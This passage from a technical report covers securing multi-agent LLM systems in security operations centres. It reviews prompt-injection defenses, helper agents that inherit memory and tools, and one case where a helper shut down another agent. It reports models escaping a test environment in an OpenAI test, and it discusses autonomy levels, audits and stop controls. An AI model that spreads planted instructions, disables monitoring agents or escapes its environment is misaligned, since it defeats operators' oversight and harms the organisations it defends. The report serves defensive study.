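To reduce these rejections, Safin and colleagues added an Observer, another call to the same model that removed claims of prior approval before the Validator read the text. The number of legitimate tasks blocked fell from 53 to 8 out of 108. The Validator also approved three of 72 unsafe tasks that it would probably have rejected if the claims had been left in, but the policy stopped all three. The planted claims were blatant, so the Observer would probably do worse against subtle ones. A SOC that uses an Observer should keep the original text as evidence.

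The study used 60 tasks, one 31-billion-parameter model and three runs per condition. Without the Observer, the share of legitimate tasks blocked varied so much between runs that its 95% interval is 28% to 70%. The test of tokens against policies ran only once.

### Combining several defenses

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested four defenses, separately and together, on a team of six agents that analyzed financial documents. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, by entry point. The last column is the average over 14 types of attack, calculated from other figures in the paper.

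| Defense | User input | Tool results | Messages between agents | Orchestrator's decisions | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in prompts only | 19 | 43 | 31 | 28 | 31.2 |
| Signed messages that record their origin | 19 | 43 | 2.8 | 18 | 21.0 |
| Filtering at every agent | 8.4 | 9.5 | 31 | 22 | 18.1 |
| Separate permissions for each role | 19 | 34 | 31 | 16 | 26.1 |
| Detection of unusual communication | 14 | 38 | 24 | 4.5 | 21.7 |
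| All four | 3.8 | 4.6 | 1.2 | 3.4 | 3.2 |

Paul and Nandy report 4.2% for the combination, which doesn't match their figures for the four categories. Either way, the combination did better than any single defense on every kind of attack. Signing mainly protected messages between agents, filtering protected user input and tool results, and detection mainly protected the orchestrator's decisions. The combination added about a quarter of a second to a workflow that took 4.8 seconds.

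Separate permissions helped least on average. They stopped every attempt to use a forbidden tool, but a misled agent can still do a lot of harm with the tools it is allowed to use, or through another agent.

The result for signed messages is harder to believe. The paper attributes it to injected instructions being unable to forge a signature. But a misled agent signs its own messages, so its false report carries a valid signature, as in the experiment by Safin and colleagues where the attacker held the key. The record of each message's origin may explain part of the improvement. Filtering also had no effect on messages between agents, which is odd because the filter inspected them too.

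The models date from 2024, and the attacks were a fixed set of 50 texts for each type. The figures are more useful for comparing the defenses than for predicting how often attacks would succeed today.

### Agents that create other agents

Many frameworks let an agent create helpers while it works. For example, an orchestrator might create one to summarize a phishing email. If the helper receives a copy of the orchestrator's memory and tools, an instruction planted in the email reaches an agent that can do far more than summarize.

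In *When Child Inherits*, Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026) found this problem in OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent framework. They gave the main agent a rule to read out a certain file whenever a message contained a keyword, then had it create a helper to tell jokes about history. The helper followed the rule too, although nobody had mentioned the file to it. Helpers also had access to nearly all tools by default, and one helper shut down another when instructed to in a message. A compromised helper could do the same to an agent monitoring it.

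Five models from other companies behaved the same way, so a SOC can't fix the problem by changing models. Two other frameworks, Hermes and Agent Zero, passed less memory to their helpers and didn't allow the same kind of shutdown. Cai and colleagues attribute the difference to missing features rather than deliberate security.

The paper proposes that software set each helper's permissions when the helper is created, based on its role and never exceeding its parent's permissions. The helper would receive only the parts of memory that its role needs, and only its parent or the main agent could stop it. The paper explains how these rules would block each attack it demonstrates but doesn't measure how well they work. Limiting memory also depends on correctly labeling what is sensitive, and the paper leaves that labeling to future work.

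### What each measure stops and leaves

The next table shows how the main containment choices apply to the incident-response team. A typed message has fixed fields with restricted values, such as a machine's identifier and an action from a short list.

| Measure | Failure it stops | Failure it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Separate permissions for each agent | A misled investigator disconnects a machine itself | The investigator leads the responder to do it |
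| No inheritance by new agents | A helper receives the orchestrator's powers and any text planted in its memory | The orchestrator repeats the planted text in the helper's instructions |
| Typed messages | A report carries a hidden instruction to the next agent | A valid field names the wrong machine |
| Isolated memory | One false note misleads the whole team | An agent repeats the false claim in a message |
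| Authorization check tied to a verifiable approval | An agent acts on a forged or reused approval, or goes beyond the policy | The policy allows the action, but the action is a mistake |
| Revocation | Agents keep using a withdrawn finding or approval | The action has already run, or an untracked copy survives |

None of these measures reliably stops a wrong but authorized action. If the policy lets the responder disconnect any infected machine and the investigator wrongly identifies a machine as infected, the responder can disconnect it even though every agent stays within its permissions and every signature is valid.

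The authorization check can catch some of these mistakes by looking up facts independently. The approval should name the alert, the action and the machine. Code can then retrieve the alert from the SIEM and confirm that it concerns that machine. In the example, the alert is about a laptop, so the code would refuse to disconnect the backup server. Because infections spread between machines, the check will sometimes refuse a correct response, so SOC analysts need a way to add a second machine to the case.

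Yang and colleagues suggest describing any defense by the path it blocks, what it can observe, when it can intervene, what it has to trust, and how the team recovers if it fails. The check that Safin and colleagues tested is well timed because it acts just before the change. It observes very little, which keeps hostile text from influencing it but also prevents it from recognizing a mistaken response. It depends on a correct policy that no agent can edit, and it doesn't help the team recover if it fails.

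### Withdrawing trust after a compromise

A team of agents can stay compromised after someone finds and deletes the planted text. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives a hypothetical case in which a company removes a malicious email, but agents that have already read it keep its instructions in memory and can pass them to rebuilt agents. Backups may contain the same instructions. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, note that shared memory makes a team much harder to restore to a clean state than a single agent.

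Helpers cause a similar problem because they work from a copy of memory made when they started. If the orchestrator later withdraws the claim that the backup server is infected, a helper may still act on it. Cai and colleagues propose a shared log of withdrawals that agents can add to but not edit, and that each agent would check before using an item from memory. In a stronger version, the software itself rejects any action based on a withdrawn item. This version is better because models often use bad data even after being warned about it.

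Revocation works only if the team can trace everything that depended on the bad finding. The log should therefore show which findings each report and approval relied on, as well as the notes used in each decision. Code can then cancel unused approvals, stop the affected helpers and reopen the cases they worked on. Short expiry times, such as five minutes, also leave fewer approvals to cancel. These steps don't undo completed actions, such as disconnecting the backup server, so the log must also show which actions ran and how to reverse them.

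Yang and colleagues say researchers have studied recovery much less than the spread of attacks. No test comparable to those above shows how quickly a team could clean up after a compromise.

### How team structure affects faulty members

Two studies of faults in teams seem to disagree about which structure is safest. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) made one member of each team produce subtle errors. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used teams with no faulty members but lost, delayed or altered their messages.

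| Structure | Performance lost with one faulty member | Tasks completed despite message faults |
|---|---|---|
| Chain, where each agent passes work to the next | 23.7% | 3.3% |
| Flat, where agents communicate as equals | 10.5% | 53.0% |
| Hierarchy | 5.5% | 3.2% |

The hierarchy ranked first in one study and last in the other. The difference probably depends on whether the deciding agent has a second source for the same information. In Huang and colleagues' hierarchies, the top agent could compare answers from several members. In Zhou and colleagues' hierarchy, the team usually failed if the message with the final evidence was lost, while the flat team could often get that evidence another way. When faults affected earlier messages, the structures differed by less than one percentage point.

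Zhou and colleagues also found that switching to the flat structure fixed 19% to 27% of failed runs, while switching models fixed at most 4.5%. About a fifth of failures were not immediately visible, and that share rose to 76% when part of a message was missing. Typed messages with required fields would make many of these failures visible.

The hierarchy's good result in the older study is also limited because the faulty agent was never at the top. *Train Locally, Learn Together* (2026) replaced team members with a model that lacked safety training and measured how often the team complied with harmful requests. The worst agent to replace was the one that combines the others' answers in a hierarchy, and the one that solves the task in a chain.

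This complicates the advice to make one agent responsible for dismissing alerts and let it read the original records. That agent can catch mistakes that summaries hide, but it is also the one an attacker gains most by misleading. It should have no permission to change systems, and it too should need a record the attacker couldn't have written before dismissing an alert.

Adding agents or links between them makes a team more resilient to random failures, according to *ResMAS* (2026). But an attacker doesn't choose an agent at random, and each added link gives hostile text another route through the team.

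When several agents share a role, software can compare their answers. Wang, Chen and Gong (2026), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, put ten agents in each role and made two of the agents in one role malicious. For each subtask, their method converts each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then picks the answer most similar to a large subset of the others. Attacks almost never succeeded, even when the attacker knew the method. Other ways of combining the answers failed in up to 100% of cases.

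The method comes with a mathematical guarantee. If every honest answer has a similarity above 1 − ε to the correct one, the chosen answer has a similarity above 1 − C²ε, where

C = 1 + 2√((m − f − 2) / (m − 2f − 1)).

Here m is the number of agents and f is the largest number that may be malicious. With ten agents and two attackers, C² is about 10. If the honest answers have a similarity of 0.98, the chosen answer is therefore guaranteed a similarity of only about 0.80. Two reports on the same alert could easily reach 0.80 even if one recommends dismissing it and the other recommends escalating it. In triage, code should compare the verdicts and the cited records directly.

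The formula also requires m to be greater than 2f + 1, so a role needs at least four agents to tolerate one malicious member. The incident-response team has one agent per role, so it lacks this protection.

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that groups of seven agents still reached agreement on school math problems with six malicious members, whereas classical methods guarantee agreement only if fewer than a third are malicious. But an honest agent can work through a math problem by itself, while a triage agent depends on evidence that may be false. Ten investigators that read the same planted log entry could all wrongly name the backup server, and a vote would confirm the mistake.

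## Deciding what may run without human approval

Several agents can agree on the wrong machine, so their agreement is a poor reason to let an action run without human approval. A SOC has to decide in advance which actions need approval, based on how much harm a mistake would do and how easily someone could undo it.

### Four levels of authority

For each action, a SOC can choose one of four levels:

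- Advice only: the agent recommends the action, and a person carries it out.
- Approval first: the agent prepares the exact action, and software runs it once a named person approves.
- Action with later review: software runs the action immediately, and a person checks it within a set time and can reverse it.
- Full autonomy: nobody reviews individual actions, though people still audit samples and watch the totals.

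Authorization checks apply at every level. The table suggests where to start with five common actions and how far to go.

| Action | Harm from a mistake | Starting level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading logs | Exposes private data or slows the SIEM | Full autonomy, with read-only access and volume limits | Full autonomy |
| Closing an alert | An attack continues unseen | Advice only | Full autonomy for some alert types, with audits |
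| Isolating a laptop | Someone loses a few hours of work | Approval first | Action with later review |
| Disabling an account | Someone can't work, or a program that uses the account stops | Approval first | Action with later review, for ordinary employees' accounts |
| Changing production code | An outage, lost data or a new flaw | Advice only, as a proposed patch | Approval first |

Closing an alert is riskier than reading a log, even though it changes no machine and one click reopens the alert. It ends human review, so a mistake can be reversed only if something else draws attention to it. The owner of a wrongly isolated laptop will complain within minutes, while a wrongly closed alert may go unnoticed until the attacker does visible damage.

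An agent should be given authority to close alerts separately for each alert type. It can begin closing alerts with an analyst's prior approval once it catches nearly all planted attacks of that type. It can close them before an analyst reviews them once analysts who haven't seen its verdicts usually reach the same verdicts. It should have full autonomy only after audits of the closed alerts find no errors.

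The evidence for letting the agent isolate laptops without approval comes from full investigations of its proposals. If 300 investigated proposals contain no mistakes, the 3/n rule puts the error rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. Approvals alone are weaker evidence because the approver may have accepted a wrong proposal. Staff should also have practiced reconnecting isolated laptops. Letting the agent disable accounts requires the same kind of evidence, collected separately, but disabling administrators' accounts should still require approval because an error could lock out the defenders.

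An agent that only suggests patches can be allowed to apply them with human approval once its patches pass the fuller tests described earlier and maintainers rarely find anything wrong with them. It should always need that approval, because restoring the old code doesn't recover data that a faulty version has destroyed. The agent can read logs without approval from the start, but a SOC should restrict this access if the agent opens records unrelated to its alerts.

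Waiting for approval also gives an intruder time. Suppose the delay costs D on average if a machine is infected, and isolating a healthy machine costs H. If p is the probability of infection, isolating immediately is cheaper when pD > (1 − p)H, or

p > H / (D + H).

If D is $5,000 and a needless isolation costs $200 in lost work, the threshold is about 4%. For a server that takes customer orders, H might be $50,000, which raises the threshold to 91%. The formula leaves out the approver's time and any mistakes the approver makes, so it is biased toward waiting. Even so, it supports isolating laptops quickly and asking first about important servers.

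### Human involvement in research and official guidance

Published research systems rarely involve people. Nie and colleagues found that people monitor the agent or approve its main results ("human on the loop") in 8% of the 100 papers they reviewed. People have to act at particular points ("human in the loop") in 5%, and they work with the agent throughout in 3%. Some papers fall into more than one category, so the three categories cover only 13 papers in total. Nie and colleagues also report that 95% of systems are fully autonomous, but they list only 44 such papers in the text, so the 95% is unreliable. These numbers don't show what working SOCs do, since a researcher running a benchmark has little need for an approver.

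Government agencies recommend much more human control. The main document, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), is joint guidance from six agencies in Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced it on May 1. The agencies advise organizations to classify each action by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to require human approval for high-impact actions. They say a person should review any request to delete logs before it is carried out. They also recommend expanding autonomy in phases and reducing it after failures.

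The agencies also want system designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when an action needs approval. If a rule lets an agent act whenever it reports high confidence, the agent is partly making that decision itself.

A weaker recommendation in the guidance is to have several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, adding a human approver only when the stakes are high. Agents often make the same mistakes, so their approval shouldn't replace a person's.

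The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) deals more directly with SOC work. It limits autonomy to actions that are narrow, approved in advance and reversible, and it calls for human approval of high-impact or "state-changing" actions. On paper, closing a familiar type of alert meets all three conditions. In the guidance's example of a SOC, the organization gradually learns to trust an AI platform to suppress false positives, but the example doesn't mention checking the suppressed alerts.

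Later advice puts more emphasis on stopping agents. In an OpenAI test with some safeguards deliberately turned off, models escaped their test environment and accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers. In response, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised in July that autonomy should increase only as confidence and assurance mature, and that operators should be able to halt agents. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre gave similar advice in August, according to MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026). Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* describes the UK advice as a step towards more formal guidance.

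The joint guidance's best-practice lists don't include an error rate at which an action should move up a level, so each SOC has to set its own.

### Four deployments

Some organizations already use agents on live alerts. Elastic, which sells a SIEM, describes the agents in its own SOC, and InfoQ's *Multi-Agent AI for Production Security Operations* describes those at a large telecom operator. In *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou describe testing an agent in a university SOC. Zane tested one in a production SOC for the 2026 master's thesis *WARDEN*.

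| Who reports it | What the figure compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic, on its own SOC | The agent's verdict and the analyst's reason for closing the case | Agreement rose from 60% to 92% |
| InfoQ, on a telecom operator | Average times to detect and respond, before and after | 40% shorter, with one twelfth of the human work |
| Banstola and colleagues, on their own agent | Time spent on the same eight tickets with and without the agent | About 40% less time |
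| Zane, on the thesis's own system | Analysts' ratings of 60 investigations | 54 rated "OK" |

#### Elastic

Elastic raised its figure without changing models. It now uses ordinary queries to gather more context before any agent runs, including written instructions for the detection rule, personnel data (such as whether an employee is about to leave), and records of how analysts closed cases from the same rule over the past 30 days. One agent looks for patterns in those cases, a second searches the logs and gives a verdict, and a third writes a summary.

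Elastic calls the result "verdict correctness", but it measures agreement with analysts who can see the verdict before they decide. When agreement was 60%, the analysts had stopped reading the summaries, so their decisions were mostly independent. Now they can click a button labeled "Close Case: AI Correct", which fills in the notes and closes the case. Some of the increase may therefore come from analysts accepting the agent's verdict instead of reaching their own.

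An agent can also agree with analysts most of the time without finding any attacks. Elastic describes a rule that fired 50 times, with 48 false positives. An agent that dismissed every alert from that rule would agree with the analysts 96% of the time. If the agent and the analyst both dismiss an attack, the case counts as correct. The agent's instructions tell it to treat analysts' past decisions as the truth, so one wrongly closed attack can become a reason to close the next.

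In a separate account of its SOC, Elastic describes software that closes alerts without human review. For alerts that involve an IP address, the software runs up to 16 queries and closes the alert if any of them matches. One query looks for a low-risk login from the same address in the past 24 hours. It doesn't check which user logged in, so a legitimate employee's login could cause the software to close an alert about an intruder using the same office IP address.

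An agent then closes any remaining alert it considers a false positive with high confidence. Elastic reports that investigations now take under 3 minutes instead of 30. No analyst judges the alerts closed this way, so the rate of agreement between analysts and the agent can't show whether any of them were attacks.

#### The telecom operator

The telecom system is a team of agents that protects the core of a 5G network. The agents use MCP to access tools and the A2A protocol to message each other. InfoQ argues that the main bottleneck in a mature SOC is keeping detection rules up to date, not triage, so the results may not carry over to a triage agent.

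Average detection time leaves out missed attacks, because an undetected attack has no detection time. Suppose a SOC detects nine attacks after one hour each and a tenth after 11 hours, for an average of two hours. A new system that misses the tenth attack and detects the other nine no faster than before would still cut the average to one hour.

#### The university SOC

Banstola and colleagues worked as entry-level analysts at the university and built a ReAct agent on gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI that they ran locally. The agent could search the SIEM, check an address's reputation and look up who owned a device. The researchers handled each of eight real tickets twice, alternating which method came first. The averages below come from their times.

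| Order | Minutes without the agent | Minutes with the agent | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the agent first | 15.9 | 6.9 | 56% |
| With the agent first | 10.4 | 10.0 | 4% |
| All eight tickets | 13.1 | 8.5 | 36% |

Whichever method came second had an advantage, because the researcher already knew the ticket. If we count only first attempts, the agent saved 37%, although this compares different tickets. A saving of about a third is therefore plausible, but the evidence is weak because it covers only eight tickets, handled by the people who built the agent.

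The study reports no accuracy figures, but it describes one serious error. The agent concluded that a web request was an attack on a database and recommended isolating a machine. The request was for an ordinary image with "Reverse(1)" in its filename, which had triggered the detection rule. When the analyst told the agent to check the traffic, it changed its verdict to a likely false positive. If the agent had been able to isolate machines without approval, it would have disconnected this one unnecessarily.

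#### WARDEN

In Zane's system, code closed nine of the 60 alerts because they matched known false positives. An agent investigated the other 51, and a second agent reviewed 35 of those investigations and changed no verdicts. The system recommends responses but cannot carry them out.

The system settled only 28 alerts itself, including the nine closed by code, and sent 32 to human review, so the analysts' 90% approval doesn't mean it could have handled 90% of the alerts alone. Analysts chose which alerts to submit, and the thesis describes these alerts as both ambiguous and simple to manage, so it is unclear how typical they were. If the system and the analyst both judged an alert harmless when it was part of an attack, the ratings would not reveal the error.

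### When analysts accept the agent's advice

Approval is a useful safeguard only if the approver catches mistakes. In its guidance for cyber defenders, the Australian Signals Directorate lists overreliance and oversight fatigue as risks. It also suggests asking vendors how they prevent automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it.

Banstola and colleagues cite a study by Singh and colleagues of more than 3,000 queries that SOC analysts sent to language models over ten months. The analysts mostly asked for explanations, scripts and summaries, and made the decisions themselves. That may change when agents attach a verdict to every alert. Elastic's analysts ignored the agents when they were often wrong, then began closing cases with one click as the agents' verdicts matched their own more often. The person who corrected the agent about the image file had helped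 build the agent and was testing it at the time. A busy analyst might not have checked as carefully.

The figures from the four deployments don't show how often analysts accept a wrong verdict, which can matter as much as the agent's accuracy. If the agent wrongly dismisses a share m of attacks and the analyst catches a share q of those errors, together they miss a share m(1 − q) of attacks. If the agent misses 10% of attacks and a careful analyst catches 80% of its errors, they miss 2%. If a better agent misses only 3%, but the analyst has learned to trust it and catches only 10% of its errors, they miss 2.7%.

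A SOC can measure q by staging attacks, labeling them as dismissed by the agent, and counting how many the analysts catch. It can also hide the agent's verdict from analysts in a random 5% to 10% of cases. If analysts agree with the agent 92% of the time when they see its verdict and 80% when they don't, seeing the verdict probably raises agreement by about 12 percentage points. For high-risk alerts, analysts can record their own decision before seeing the agent's, though this reduces the time saved.

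### Going live

A SOC can introduce an agent in four stages, one alert type at a time:

1. Silent running: the agent investigates live alerts, but analysts don't see its verdicts. When the two disagree, a second analyst decides without knowing which verdict came from the agent.
2. Visible advice: analysts see the verdicts in most cases, and the SOC measures how often they accept wrong ones.
3. Limited action: analysts approve each closing at first. Later, software closes the alerts, and a person reviews every closing the same day.
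4. Wider action: software closes that type of alert without individual review, and analysts audit a random sample.

Silent running should last at least a month so that it covers routine events such as software updates and month-end processing. Analysts miss attacks too, so agreeing with them is not enough to pass this stage. The SOC should also plant attacks throughout this period, about 300 of them if it wants the same 1% limit on the miss rate.

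### Auditing closed alerts

Planted attacks cover only the methods the testers thought of. Random audits can find others, but the SOC has to choose carefully which alerts to sample. An audit can test whether the share of attacks among closed alerts is below the earlier 0.4% threshold for dismissal. By the 3/n rule, the SOC would have to check 3 / 0.004 = 750 closed alerts without finding an attack.

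In the invented SOC, only 0.1% of all alerts are attacks, so a system that closed everything would easily meet the 0.4% limit. The audit is more useful on a type of alert that is more often real. Suppose the SOC receives 5,000 alerts a month about unusual logins to administrators' accounts, and 100 of them are attacks. The agent closes 4,800. If it instead closed all 5,000, 2% of the closed alerts would be attacks, and an audit of 750 would almost certainly find some.

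Auditing about 25 of these alerts a day at $40 each would cost about $30,000 a month, compared with $200,000 for reviewing all 5,000. If the audits find no attacks, the closed alerts probably contain fewer than 19 of the month's 100 attacks. Planted attacks give a much tighter upper limit on the miss rate, but the audits cover the attacks the SOC actually receives.

If the sample contains one attack, the SOC needs about 1,190 checks to support the same limit, and it should find out why the agent closed that alert. If auditors recognize only 80% of attacks, they need about 940 checks that find no attacks, instead of 750. Code should choose the sample. Auditors should start from the original logs, because the agent's summary may omit the evidence that the agent missed.

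### Checking for drift

A change to the model, a prompt, a tool, a detection rule or a log format can alter the agent's decisions without an error message. Before each change goes live, the SOC should run the old and new versions on the same labeled alerts and planted attacks, then have someone read every case where their decisions differ. The new version can then run silently for a few days. Agents that learn from recent cases, like Elastic's, can change without a new release, so they also need this test on a regular schedule.

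Daily counts of escalated alerts can reveal unplanned changes. The invented SOC's system escalates about 130 alerts a day. If alerts were independent, the standard deviation would be about √130, or 11, so a count below 96 or above 164 would be rare. Real alerts come in bursts, so a SOC should set these limits from its own history, separately for each alert type. A sudden drop might mean someone fixed a noisy detection rule or a server stopped sending logs. The SOC should also track failed searches, empty results and the share of verdicts that analysts overturn.

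### Stopping and rolling back

The stop control should be ordinary software that the agents can't change. It should revoke their credentials, cancel actions that haven't run yet and send new alerts to people. Any analyst on duty should be able to use it without asking permission. Machines the agents have isolated should stay isolated until someone checks them, since reconnecting all of them at once could let a real attack spread.

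A SOC that normally gives its analysts 130 alerts a day can't suddenly give them 10,000 when its AI tool stops, so it needs a fallback, such as its older filtering rules and a list of the alert types to read first. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends testing how defensive work continues when an AI tool fails, and the simplest test is to stop the tool on purpose as practice.

Rolling back an update means restoring the last working version, including its prompts, rules and stored notes. The SOC must also recheck the decisions the faulty version made. If a faulty update runs for three days in the invented SOC, it may close nearly 30,000 alerts, far too many for analysts to read. Software can reopen them all and run them through the restored version, which would probably escalate no more than about 390. Analysts should read those first, then audit a sample of the rest.
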